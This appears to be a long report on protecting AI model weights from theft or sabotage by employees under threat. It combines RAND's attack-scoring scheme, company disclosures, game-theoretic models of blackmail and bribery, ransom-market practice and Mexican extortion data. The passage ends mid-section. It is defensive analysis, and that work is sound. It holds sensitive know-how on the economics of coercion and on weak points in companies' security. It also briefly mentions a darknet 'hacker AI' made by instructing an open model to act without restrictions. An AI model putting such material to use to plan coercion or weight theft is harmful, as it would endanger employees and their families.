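# Protecting AI model weights when employees can be threatened

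## Model weights, the people who can reach them, and what coercion means

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use the models only through an online service. Some of their employees, and some people at their suppliers, need access to the weights or to the machines that hold them. Someone can threaten one of these people, or that person's family, to force them to misuse their access. There is very little direct evidence from AI companies on how likely this is or what works against it. Most of the relevant evidence comes from banks, ports, cryptocurrency and espionage, where criminals and states have coerced people for their access for much longer.

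### Why a copy is enough

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its numbers until its predictions improve. The final numbers, called weights, are the product of nearly everything the company paid for: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, is the main public study of how to protect them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that have long since been superseded.

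Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. To run the copy, they need only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer cannot block requests to the stolen copy, suspend accounts, watch for misuse or take the file back. RAND (2024) noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. These were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND does not attribute either leak to threats.

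The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and stop. An engineer under threat could recite an architecture or training method from memory anywhere, but not the weights. To get the weights through a coerced employee, the coercer needs that employee to act on the company's own systems, where other people and controls can intervene. Much of the case for technical defences against coercion rests on this fact.

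### Who has access

RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect a model: while training it, while doing research on it, while using it internally, while serving it to customers, and when a separate organisation runs it on its own premises. Each setting involves different staff. Researchers train models and adjust trained ones. Infrastructure engineers maintain the computing clusters and storage, and security engineers manage permissions and encryption keys. Data-centre technicians have physical access to the machines. Many of those machines belong to cloud providers, whose employees don't work for the AI company. Other vendors that configure servers or monitor security alerts may also hold data or credentials. Below, "keyholder" means an employee whose approval, credential or physical access is needed to reach or move the weights.

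A list of keyholders based on job titles would probably be too short. RAND's definition of a "sensitive interaction" includes direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. An engineer can meet this definition without ever opening a weight file, and would then belong on the defender's list.

Some of the experts RAND consulted strongly believed that a company cannot secure its weights unless it drastically cuts the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The number matters for coercion because the company would have to protect each person who can release the weights alone, and usually that person's family too. If no one can release them alone, the number matters much less.

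Access to a model is also different from access to its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the weights, and Anthropic could end their access because the models still ran under its control. Nothing suggests that anyone had threatened the contractors.

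### Theft and sabotage

A person with access to training systems could be forced to damage a model instead of copying it, by corrupting its training data, altering its code or destroying stored work. A company can often repair such damage if it notices in time and has kept clean copies, but it cannot undo a theft. Sabotage is worse when nobody notices it, because the company then keeps building on a model it wrongly trusts.

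Theft and sabotage call for partly different defences. A thief has to get terabytes out of the building or the network, so limits on outgoing data help. Sabotage sends nothing out, so the defender has to rely on controlling and reviewing changes. RAND's study covered only theft, not the poisoning of training data or the wider task of protecting a model's integrity and availability. Its scores and security levels therefore don't measure how well a company would withstand a coerced saboteur. A coerced insider could do either kind of harm, but nearly all the AI-specific evidence concerns theft.

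### Coercion, bribery, deception and conviction

A coerced insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it because of a threat to themselves or to someone else. Extortion, a wider term, means obtaining money, goods or an act by threatening harm. RAND counts legal and financial harm as well as physical harm, and includes threats against the target's friends and family.

RAND classes extortion as "human intelligence", the intelligence services' term for getting secrets through people instead of machines. The category also includes "bribes and cooperation", which covers employees who help for money, out of resentment or for a cause. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and her recruiters won her over by appealing to her opposition to American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen, who spied from within the FBI, claimed he did it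 purely for money, though people who knew him suspected other motives too. Deception differs from both extortion and cooperation because the employee does not understand what they are doing or for whom. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, so an employee who would never knowingly help a foreign state may believe they are helping someone else.

Bribery, persuasion and coercion can look the same in an access log, but the employee's motives differ. A bribed or persuaded employee wants the scheme to work, while a coerced one gains nothing from it and would usually be glad to see it fail if nobody got hurt. A coerced employee may therefore cooperate with the employer if they can ask for help safely. But they may show none of the warning signs that background checks tend to look for, such as debts, grudges and foreign sympathies. Company loyalty also protects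 less against a threat to an employee's child than against a bribe.

In a common intermediate case, someone persuades an employee to commit a small breach that seems harmless, then reveals that it was serious and threatens to expose them unless they do more. RAND treats this as extortion in which adversaries "generate their own leverage". The employee bears some blame for the first breach, which began with deception or petty bribery. Once threatened, though, they act because of the threat and so meet the definition of a coerced insider.

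This case is still worth distinguishing from that of an employee whose relative is in danger. Here the employee fears dismissal, disgrace or prosecution, and the employer has a good deal of control over the first and some influence over the others. If staff believe that a prompt confession will bring lenient treatment, the threat loses much of its force, whereas no personnel policy can weaken a threat of violence that much. The compromised employee also has something to hide, which makes them less likely to come forward than someone who has done nothing wrong.

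RAND's catalogue of attack methods reasonably lists some cases that fit the definition under entries other than extortion, so its extortion score reflects only part of the coercion that staff might face. The "military takeover" entry includes the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The entry for physical access to devices includes a NASA laboratory employee whom US border officers detained and pressed into letting them search his work phone. Pressure on a whole company, through its investors or the law, has a separate entry.

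### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, including extortion. It sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. Each class includes the capacities of those below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3 can probably withstand attackers up to OC3. RAND describes the top level more cautiously, saying that a company at SL5 could "plausibly" claim to thwart most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve this.

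RAND gave each vector a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class, and each score represents a range of probabilities. The table lists each class's score for extortion.

| Attacker class in RAND's scheme | Rough upper limit of the operation | Extortion score | Chance of success | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | 1 | Up to 20% | SL1 |
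| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | Up to 20% | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | 4 | 60–80% | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources | 4 | 60–80% | SL4 |
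| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | 5 | Over 80% | SL5 |

RAND places a defence in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the attack in question. Because the score rises sharply between OC2 and OC3, defences against extortion begin at SL3. RAND acknowledges that its SL2 threat model excludes insiders and that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. Personal protection for people who handle sensitive material appears only at SL5, which seems inconsistent with the score of 4 for criminal syndicates.

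### How far to trust the extortion scores

The scores are expert judgements, based on RAND's interviews with 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts first estimated feasibility on the five-point scale. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores. Most commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, because RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. RAND set aside claims that contradicted documented cases. Each published score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic mean, partly because some experts gave ranges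 or comments instead of numbers.

The experts' estimates are also narrower than the phrase "chance of success" suggests. They assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, which no leading AI developer should resemble. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several obstacles remain. The score describes the most capable attacker in the class. It assumes that this attacker wants the weights, and reflects whether they could use extortion and would accept its costs and risks if the theft required it.

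So a score of 4 does not mean that a syndicate has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of stealing a model by threatening someone, and it does not measure how often anyone tries. If each attempt had a 60 per cent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.4ⁿ. That is zero with no attempts, 60 per cent with one, 84 per cent with two and about 94 per cent with three. The result depends mostly on the number of attempts, which RAND did not estimate for extortion. Crime statistics and case records from other industries are the best available substitute.

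The low scores are more doubtful than the high ones. RAND says in its description of extortion that attackers of modest ability can have significant leverage, and that even minor criminals can make a credible threat of violence. Yet it gives OC1 and OC2 the lowest possible score. These are consistent if a minor criminal could frighten an employee but would not know what to demand, or could not use the employee's compliance to get closer to the weights. That may well be true of most minor criminals. But RAND defines its classes largely by expertise in information security, and a gang that cannot write software may still be good at intimidating people. A kidnapping group with no technical skill would be hard to place on the scale. RAND acknowledges that it has combined several qualities in one ranking, and it invites companies to adjust for the threats they foresee. A company with staff in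 a place where violent extortion is common has good reason to do so.

The experts also did not reach a consensus on the scores. RAND reports that opinions on digital attacks varied relatively little, while human intelligence was among the categories that drew "very varied responses". Across all vectors, the experts agreed more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores for states are less certain than they look. But they largely agreed that insiders in general are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

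RAND returned to the subject in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the know-how behind AI systems and identifies 44 ways to obtain it. Its experts rated human intelligence threats, along with other risks from weaknesses in personnel and process, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 upwards. This is compatible with the 1s that RAND gave for extortion in 2024, because the finding covers a broad group of threats, including employees who let things slip in conversation, and a few spoken sentences can give away an insight but not terabytes of weights. The finding is a reason to doubt that weak attackers pose no human threat to AI companies, but it is not a new score for extortion.

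### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

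Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some weight, because many of the controls that matter most against insiders, such as who can approve which actions and how closely the company monitors them, are hard to judge from outside. A review with full access could have produced either a higher or a lower rating.

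Coverage of the story focused on China and hacking, and described SL3 as sufficient against criminals. RAND's definition also includes insiders, and SL3 is the first level at which a company should be able to withstand its own staff misusing their access, whether willingly or under threat. If the two companies are just below SL3, they do not yet fully meet the first RAND level that addresses coerced employees. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that to go further, the companies would need to isolate systems, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access, and that this could slow the development of their models.

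Anthropic's own account of its security is not much more reassuring. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter standard the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as partly a way to keep weights from being stolen. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, that its security for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It also said that sophisticated insiders were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, as were states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer has good enough security for such models and that it was investing heavily to reach that level.

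Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, used "sophisticated insider" for any employee who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. If the August report keeps that meaning, the excluded group consists of ordinary engineers and researchers with the relevant permissions. These keyholders are the people a coercer would have most reason to threaten. A threat can turn one of them into a sophisticated insider in this sense without changing their skills or loyalties.

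Anthropic has also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The warning appears in the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026. Companies list many hazards in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows only that Anthropic considers the threat foreseeable. In the same filing, Anthropic reports that it has already had job applicants with false identities, but it describes pressure on employees only as a possibility. The concern has some basis elsewhere in the industry, since the same article mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff of the data-analysis company Palantir.

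There appears to be no public case of anyone obtaining model weights by coercing an employee. The only example in RAND's entry on extortion is an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such attacks have been rare. Few companies have had weights worth this kind of risk, and only in recent years. Several of RAND's national-security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that lost its weights this way would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and fear of the attacker would give the employee a more urgent reason.

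## What economic theory says about when threats against employees pay

A threat against an employee leads to stolen weights only if the attacker thinks the threat is worth making and the employee thinks it is worth giving in. Economists and game theorists have studied both decisions since the 1950s, in work on diplomats, shopkeepers, judges and kidnappers. Their models cannot give the number of attempts, which RAND left open, but they show what that number depends on and which of those factors a company can change.

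### The two inequalities

The employee complies when

q × H > K

and the attacker acts when

s × V > C + E.

The values in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the inequalities work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | The probability, in the employee's mind, that the attacker will carry out the threat if the employee refuses | 0.5 |
| H | The harm threatened, as the employee values it | 100 |
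| K | The cost of complying: guilt, dismissal, possible prosecution | 20 |
| s | The attacker's estimate of the chance of getting usable weights | 0.1 |
| V | What the weights are worth to the attacker | $20 million |
| C | The cost of the operation | $0.5 million |
| E | Expected punishment: the chance of being caught times what the attacker would pay to avoid the penalty | 0.3 × $3 million = $0.9 million |

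The employee weighs 50 (0.5 × 100) against 20 and complies. The attacker weighs an expected gain of $2 million against costs of $1.4 million and goes ahead. The attack breaks even at a 7 per cent chance of success, which is the costs divided by the prize. If the company adds safeguards that cut the chance of success to 5 per cent, the attack is no longer profitable. In a country where the police would catch the attacker 5 per cent of the time instead of 30, the expected punishment drops to $150,000 and the break-even chance to 3.25 per cent, so the same safeguards would be too weak to make the attack unprofitable.

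The employee's decision also affects the attacker's, because s is the chance that the employee gives in multiplied by the chance that an employee who gives in can deliver the weights. A company can reduce either factor. If staff believe that it can get a threatened family to safety quickly, q falls, so the company needs to tell them about the protection it offers. If q were 0.15, the employee in the example would refuse.

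The first inequality condenses a game from Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Ellsberg stressed that the payoffs are subjective, which limits what anyone can calculate from them. A parent, for example, may put no finite value on H, in which case almost any believable threat succeeds.

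A company could also try to raise K by harshly punishing employees who comply. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of quotations from the economist's 1960 book, includes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. This holds if the attacker knows of the penalty and expects it to prevent compliance. In the example, the penalty would have to raise K above 50. It would also punish people who had already been threatened and give them a reason to hide what had happened.

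### Whether the threat is believable

Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the attacker worse off than doing nothing. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) builds its account of threats on this difficulty. Attackers have to convince the victim beforehand that they would carry out the threat, often by putting at risk a reputation they will need later. A gang that extorts a whole district has such a reputation to protect, but someone who wants one company's weights once has less reason to punish a refusal, unless they expect to threaten a colleague next.

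That should not reassure a defender much, because a few examples can frighten many people. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) describes a campaign by the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, which demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. The campaign shows that an attacker need not carry out many threats for q to be high. The figures can't be used to estimate how many engineers would give in, though, because FARC was an armed force with a long record of killing, and resigning is easier on the conscience than helping a thief.

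The employee must also believe that complying will bring safety. Schelling pointed out that a kidnapper and a prisoner may both want a release but have no way to make the prisoner's promise of silence binding. The attacker's promise not to harm an employee who complies is similarly hard to make binding. Strictly, q should therefore be how much complying reduces the chance of harm. If the employee in the example expects a 50 per cent chance of harm after refusing and 40 per cent after complying, the reduction is worth only 10 units, so refusing is the better choice. Few people under threat will reason this calmly, but a company can tell staff in advance that compliance does not guarantee anyone's safety.

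In the model, policing matters only through E, so more policing always helps. But in *Extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) model gangs that prey on businesses and find that the gangs may increase their activity when police protection increases. This result may not carry over to weight theft, because the gangs live off many businesses, whereas a weights thief may need to succeed only once. It is still a reason to judge a location by how much extortion happens there rather than by its government's spending on police.

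### When being unable to comply deters

A person who visibly cannot do what an attacker wants is a poor target. Schelling gave everyday examples. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock. Time locks on bank vaults protect bank staff in the same way, and a compulsory secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove how they voted. Yale's rule that instructors could not change a recorded grade protected them from students. Schelling also noted that assigning watchmen and police officers in random pairs protects them from threats and limits bribery.

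The equivalent for model weights is a system in which no single keyholder can release them. In the second inequality, this lowers s, but only if the attacker knows about it. Schelling insisted that the inability must be evident before the attacker commits to the threat, so an explanation from an engineer who has already been kidnapped comes too late. The rule therefore works better the more widely it is known, unlike a hidden alarm. The company can publish the rule without revealing how it enforces it.

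The attacker also has to believe the rule, and every company has a motive to claim that its staff are powerless. Kidnappers are used to hearing that there is no more money. According to *The Price of a Life*, a chapter on ransom bargaining, they release hostages only when they think they have extracted all the money available, and families have to send psychologically painful signals to convince them. A bank's time lock is easier to believe because it binds everyone, including the manager, every day. An AI company whose engineers routinely bypass its approval rule in emergencies will be harder to believe, because former staff and contractors know about the bypass. Outside auditors could help by publicly confirming that the rule has no emergency bypass.

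Making employees unable to comply with a threat can also shift the threat to someone else. Schelling imagined a house buyer who makes a binding bet that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can then offer money to the other party to cancel the bet. Similarly, if engineers cannot export weights but an administrator can change the rule that stops them, an attacker has reason to threaten the administrator instead. The rule therefore protects the weights only if changing it is as hard as breaking it.

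Misinformed attackers are a more serious problem for this argument. Suppose the true chance of success is 1 per cent but the attacker thinks it is 10. The attacker goes ahead, the theft probably fails, and the employee suffers anyway. Publicity reduces such mistakes, and a capable group planning an expensive operation will probably check whether the employee can comply, but some attackers will not. Inability to comply therefore protects the weights better than it protects the staff, who need separate protection even where the technical controls are excellent.

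The secret ballot protects voters partly because a coercer cannot check whether they obeyed. An employee ordered to steal weights has little of this protection, since the coercer can run the stolen file and see whether it works. Sabotage is harder to check. Someone who orders an employee to corrupt a model in training may have no reliable way to tell whether the employee did it, and so has less to gain from giving the order.

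### Threats make bribes cheaper

An attacker need not choose between threatening an employee and paying one. Colombian drug cartels offered officials "plata o plomo", silver or lead, and Dal Bó and colleagues modelled that offer. In the symbols used above, the target accepts when

b + p ≥ K,

where b is the bribe and p is the threatened punishment. The model assumes that the target believes the threat completely, so p takes the place of q × H. Every unit of threat saves the attacker a unit of bribe.

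The two instruments cost the attacker money in different circumstances. The attacker pays the bribe only if the target complies, and has to carry out the punishment only if the target does not. Dal Bó and colleagues let γ stand for the chance that the target is able to accept. With probability 1 − γ the target cannot, perhaps because someone is watching, or will not at any price. The smallest prize that makes the attempt worthwhile is then

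cost of the bribe + ((1 − γ)/γ) × cost of the punishment.

The next table shows what the formula gives when K is 10 and a bribe or punishment of size x costs the attacker x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. These numbers are also invented.

| Chance that the target can comply (γ) | Attacker's best threat | Attacker's best bribe | Smallest prize worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 10 |
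| 50% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Any, using bribes alone | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Threats bring in attackers who would gain too little to justify bribery alone. Weak policing strengthens this effect. If it halved the cost of carrying out punishments, then at γ = 50 per cent the attacker's best threat would rise from 5 to about 6.7, and the smallest prize worth pursuing would fall from 25 to about 17. An AI company operating where extortion is common should therefore expect more bribery as well as more threats, and should not assume that someone who offers a small bribe is harmless.

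Making employees less able to comply raises the smallest prize worth pursuing. It also shifts attackers from threats towards money, because an attacker who threatens someone unable to comply is left with a punishment to carry out and gains nothing from it. A company that splits access among several people should therefore expect the remaining approaches to rely more on bribery. The model omits any fixed cost of planning, which would strengthen the deterrent because the attacker would have to recover that cost from fewer successes.

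In the model, targets who refuse a bribe end up with their wage minus the punishment. Those who accept are equally badly off, because the bribe falls short of the cost of complying by the same amount. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that able people avoid jobs that expose them to threats. Engineers with offers from several companies can likewise decline to become keyholders. The paper also concludes that limiting the scope for pressure may be cheaper than paying enough to attract able people. When Colombian court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of higher pay.

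The model must be applied to AI companies with some care because it concerns public officials. Dal Bó and colleagues assume for simplicity that nobody bribes or threatens people in private jobs, reasoning that private managers are probably harder to influence. That reasoning depends on employers monitoring their staff closely, so it applies only to companies that do. The model also gives the attacker all the bargaining power, but an employee who can call on their employer for help has more options than a provincial judge facing a cartel.

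### What the ransom trade can and cannot teach

Kidnapping for ransom is the form of extortion in which the victims' side is best organised. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers keep the trade orderly. About 20 firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market compete to sell kidnap cover, but all follow the same rules for resolving cases, and Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks them. The firms' consultants check that the hostage is alive, bargain slowly and arrange the payment. They avoid quick, large ransoms because news of them attracts more kidnappers. Piracy surged in Somalia after a few very high payments. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) describes Lloyd's as a club that does some of the work of a government.

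Most of these kidnappings end with payments of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and about 98 per cent of insured victims of criminal kidnapping come home safely. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* cites Shortland's estimate that hostages taken for money face a 9 per cent risk of death during negotiations without kidnapping insurance and 2 per cent with it. The insurers' methods may explain much of the gap, but part of it may arise because insured people tend to work for large organisations with security staff.

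Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, asks how employers can look after a kidnapped employee without encouraging every criminal group in the region to target them repeatedly. An AI company that quickly paid a large sum to free one engineer would raise V for everyone considering the next kidnapping. Ransom negotiations normally end with the payer pleading that it has run out of money, and a rich company has trouble making that plea.

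If the attacker demands weights instead of money, much of this system stops working. Keeping ransoms down depends on haggling and delaying while the kidnapper holds something the other side can get back. No later agreement can undo a theft of weights. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a study by Shortland and two colleagues for the British defence think tank RUSI, reached a similar conclusion about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The study drew on a workshop of 25 specialists in kidnapping and ransomware, who agreed that the rules of kidnap negotiation could not be a blueprint for ransomware. It also found that insurers had no proven way to lower ransoms, especially where criminals had taken data.

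Delay can still help if it comes before the weights are copied. A waiting period on large exports, or a limit on how fast data can leave, gives the employer time to notice and the police time to look for a hostage. Slow bargaining serves the same purpose in ransom cases, but a negotiator cannot add a delay once the weights are gone, so the company has to build it into its systems in advance. The consultants' other skills, such as establishing whether a hostage is alive and supporting the family, are still useful here.

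### Who would buy stolen weights

A gang that cannot use weights itself has to find a buyer, so its V is whatever the buyer offers. Small criminals seem unlikely to offer much. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a Russian study of "hacker AI" services priced from $60 to $700. Researchers from ITMO University and the security company Positive Technologies examined the leaked code of one service and found an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. If each had paid once at the top price, the service would have earned $140,000. The researchers also judged that open-weight models do about as well as closed ones on hacking tasks. If so, most criminals have little reason to pay for stolen weights, though they would have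 more reason if the best closed models were far ahead.

The market for access to models is bigger. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Google's researchers found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks an account. For a customer who only wants to use a model, a cheap stolen login is far more convenient than terabytes of weights and the hardware to run them. But the same article also describes groups that break into companies' cloud servers to run their own AI models, so a seller might be able to offer a stolen model as a service without paying for the computing power.

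People do try to sell other things that belong to AI companies. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that someone was offering Mistral's code for sale, and that it closely resembled material from a leak in May. This doesn't show that anyone bought the code or would buy weights, but the seller evidently thought a buyer might exist. Shortland explains in King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026) that stolen art is hard to sell partly because a register flags it to dealers and auction houses, whereas thieves can melt down jewellery. Weights are more like jewellery, because a buyer can run them without a dealer ever seeing them. However, the seller can keep a copy and sell it again, so a buyer who wants an exclusive advantage should pay less.

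The thief could also demand money from the developer by threatening to publish the weights. MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, in *Ransomware*, found that criminals earn less from exploiting stolen data in other ways than from extortion that locks victims out of their systems. A developer keeps its own copy of the weights, so the thief could charge only for not publishing them, and the developer could never confirm that the thief had deleted every copy. A policy of not paying, announced before any theft, would lower V for this kind of attacker.

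Rival companies might value the weights much more, but they can also copy a model's abilities through its answers. According to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026), US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. Copying gives a rival less than the weights would, but carries none of the risk of a kidnapping. The two inequalities don't account for such alternatives. An attacker who has one will choose coercion only if it offers a better return, so coercion may become more attractive as developers block the easier methods.

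States have the most obvious use for the weights and the least fear of punishment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state values a model at $1 billion, spends $10 million on the operation and expects no penalty. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. Extra policing hardly changes this calculation. A state can still lose agents and diplomatic standing if it is exposed, and it may prefer a quieter method, but the company's main defence is to make s very low. A state can also shield criminals who work for it. Shortland says that Russia regards ransomware groups as "just internet startups". A gang with a state customer and a state protector has a V as high as a government's and an E close to zero, even if it has no use for the weights itself.

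## What national crime data show about extortion and kidnapping

Official figures on extortion in the same place can differ widely. Mexican prosecutors recorded about 12,000 extortion victims in 2025, or 33 a day, according to Vanguardia's *Persiste extorsión en México* (2026). Mexico's national statistics institute, INEGI, estimated from a survey that criminals extorted businesses 787,000 times that same year. An AI company estimating how often people are threatened where its staff live needs to understand why these figures differ.

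### Records, surveys and ratings

Police and prosecutors record a crime only if someone reports it and an official classifies it correctly. A low extortion figure can mean that extortion is rare, that victims are too frightened to report it, or that officials file it under another name. But these records cover the whole population all year, so they are useful for rare crimes such as kidnapping.

Victim surveys ask a random sample of people or businesses about crimes they have suffered, including those they didn't report to the police. They find far more extortion than police records do, but the results depend on how the questions are worded and who answers. They also measure rare crimes poorly. In a survey of 10,000 households, 20 mistaken reports of kidnapping would suggest a rate of two per 1,000 households, even if no household had suffered one.

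Expert ratings are meant to cover extortion that victims don't report to the police or to survey interviewers. For its Global Organized Crime Index, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime has specialists score each country from 1 to 10 on extortion and protection rackets. They can give a high score to a country where gangs have so much control that shopkeepers pay without being threatened. But a country's reputation may influence its score, and a national score doesn't show differences between cities. A company also can't convert the score into a yearly risk, because a score of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much extortion as a score of 4.

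Some indices combine several kinds of evidence. Coparmex (2026), Mexico's employers' confederation, rates extortion using official crime rates, the share of crimes missing from official records, and how unsafe people feel. News coverage of extortion can make people feel less safe even when extortion hasn't changed.

### Extortion of Mexican businesses

INEGI surveys businesses every two years. Its *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización de Empresas (ENVE) 2024* (2024) sampled 36,892 businesses with fixed premises, excluding public bodies and individual farmers, and had a response rate of 82 per cent. Interviewers asked the most senior person at each business about crimes during 2023. That person would normally know about a demand for protection money, but might not know if someone had threatened an employee at home.

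The 2026 edition used a sample of similar size and asked about 2025. The table compares the two editions. The 2023 figures come from INEGI's release, and the 2025 figures come from El Economista's *Extorsión, delito que más afecta a empresas del país* (2026) and El Mercurio de Tamaulipas' *Tres millones de delitos contra negocios durante 2025* (2026).

| Crimes against Mexican businesses | 2023 | 2025 |
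|---|---|---|
| Extortions | 747,000 | 787,000 |
| Extortions per 10,000 businesses | 1,562 | 1,467 |
| Demands for protection money | 113,000, including other extortion in the street or on the premises | 265,000 |
| Businesses that suffered any crime | 27.2% | 25.9% |
| Crimes of all kinds missing from official records | 90.3% | 91.8% |

The number of extortions rose while the rate fell, because INEGI counted more businesses in 2025. The rate was 1,467 extortions per 10,000 businesses, but fewer than 15 per cent of businesses were victims, since some were extorted more than once.

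Criminals made 91 per cent of the 2025 extortion demands by telephone, but that share does not show how many of the threats were empty. Some callers are strangers bluffing from far away, and others may belong to a gang that controls the victim's street. Aristegui Noticias' *La inseguridad frena las inversiones en México, según una encuesta* (2026) puts the number of telephone demands at 716,000, which leaves about 71,000 made some other way. About 265,000 of all the extortions were demands for protection money, which gangs charge a business for leaving it alone. If both figures are right, at least 194,000 of the demands for protection money came by telephone.

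The figure for protection money rose from 113,000 to 265,000 in two years, but the two numbers may not cover the same cases, so they are poor evidence that the practice more than doubled.

INEGI also found that victims handed over what the criminals wanted in 67 per cent of cases in 2023. It is unclear from its release whether this covers all extortion or only extortion in person. Either way, many businesses can absorb a payment as a business cost, so the figure is a poor guide to how many keyholders would give in.

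### Extortion of households

INEGI defines extortion broadly in ENVIPE, its yearly household survey. It asks about threats, pressure or deception that criminals used to demand money or goods, or to make the person do something or stop doing it. The last part would cover an employee ordered to copy a file. Because deception counts, the definition also includes calls from people who falsely claim to be holding a relative.

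*Extorsiones pegan a uno de cada 7 hogares en el país* (Hernández, 2026) reports that extortion affected one in seven Mexican households. If that figure rests on a definition as broad as ENVIPE's, it may include many families who received a threatening call and hung up. It would then measure how often Mexicans hear threats much better than how often anyone could carry them out.

### The dark figure and the odds of punishment

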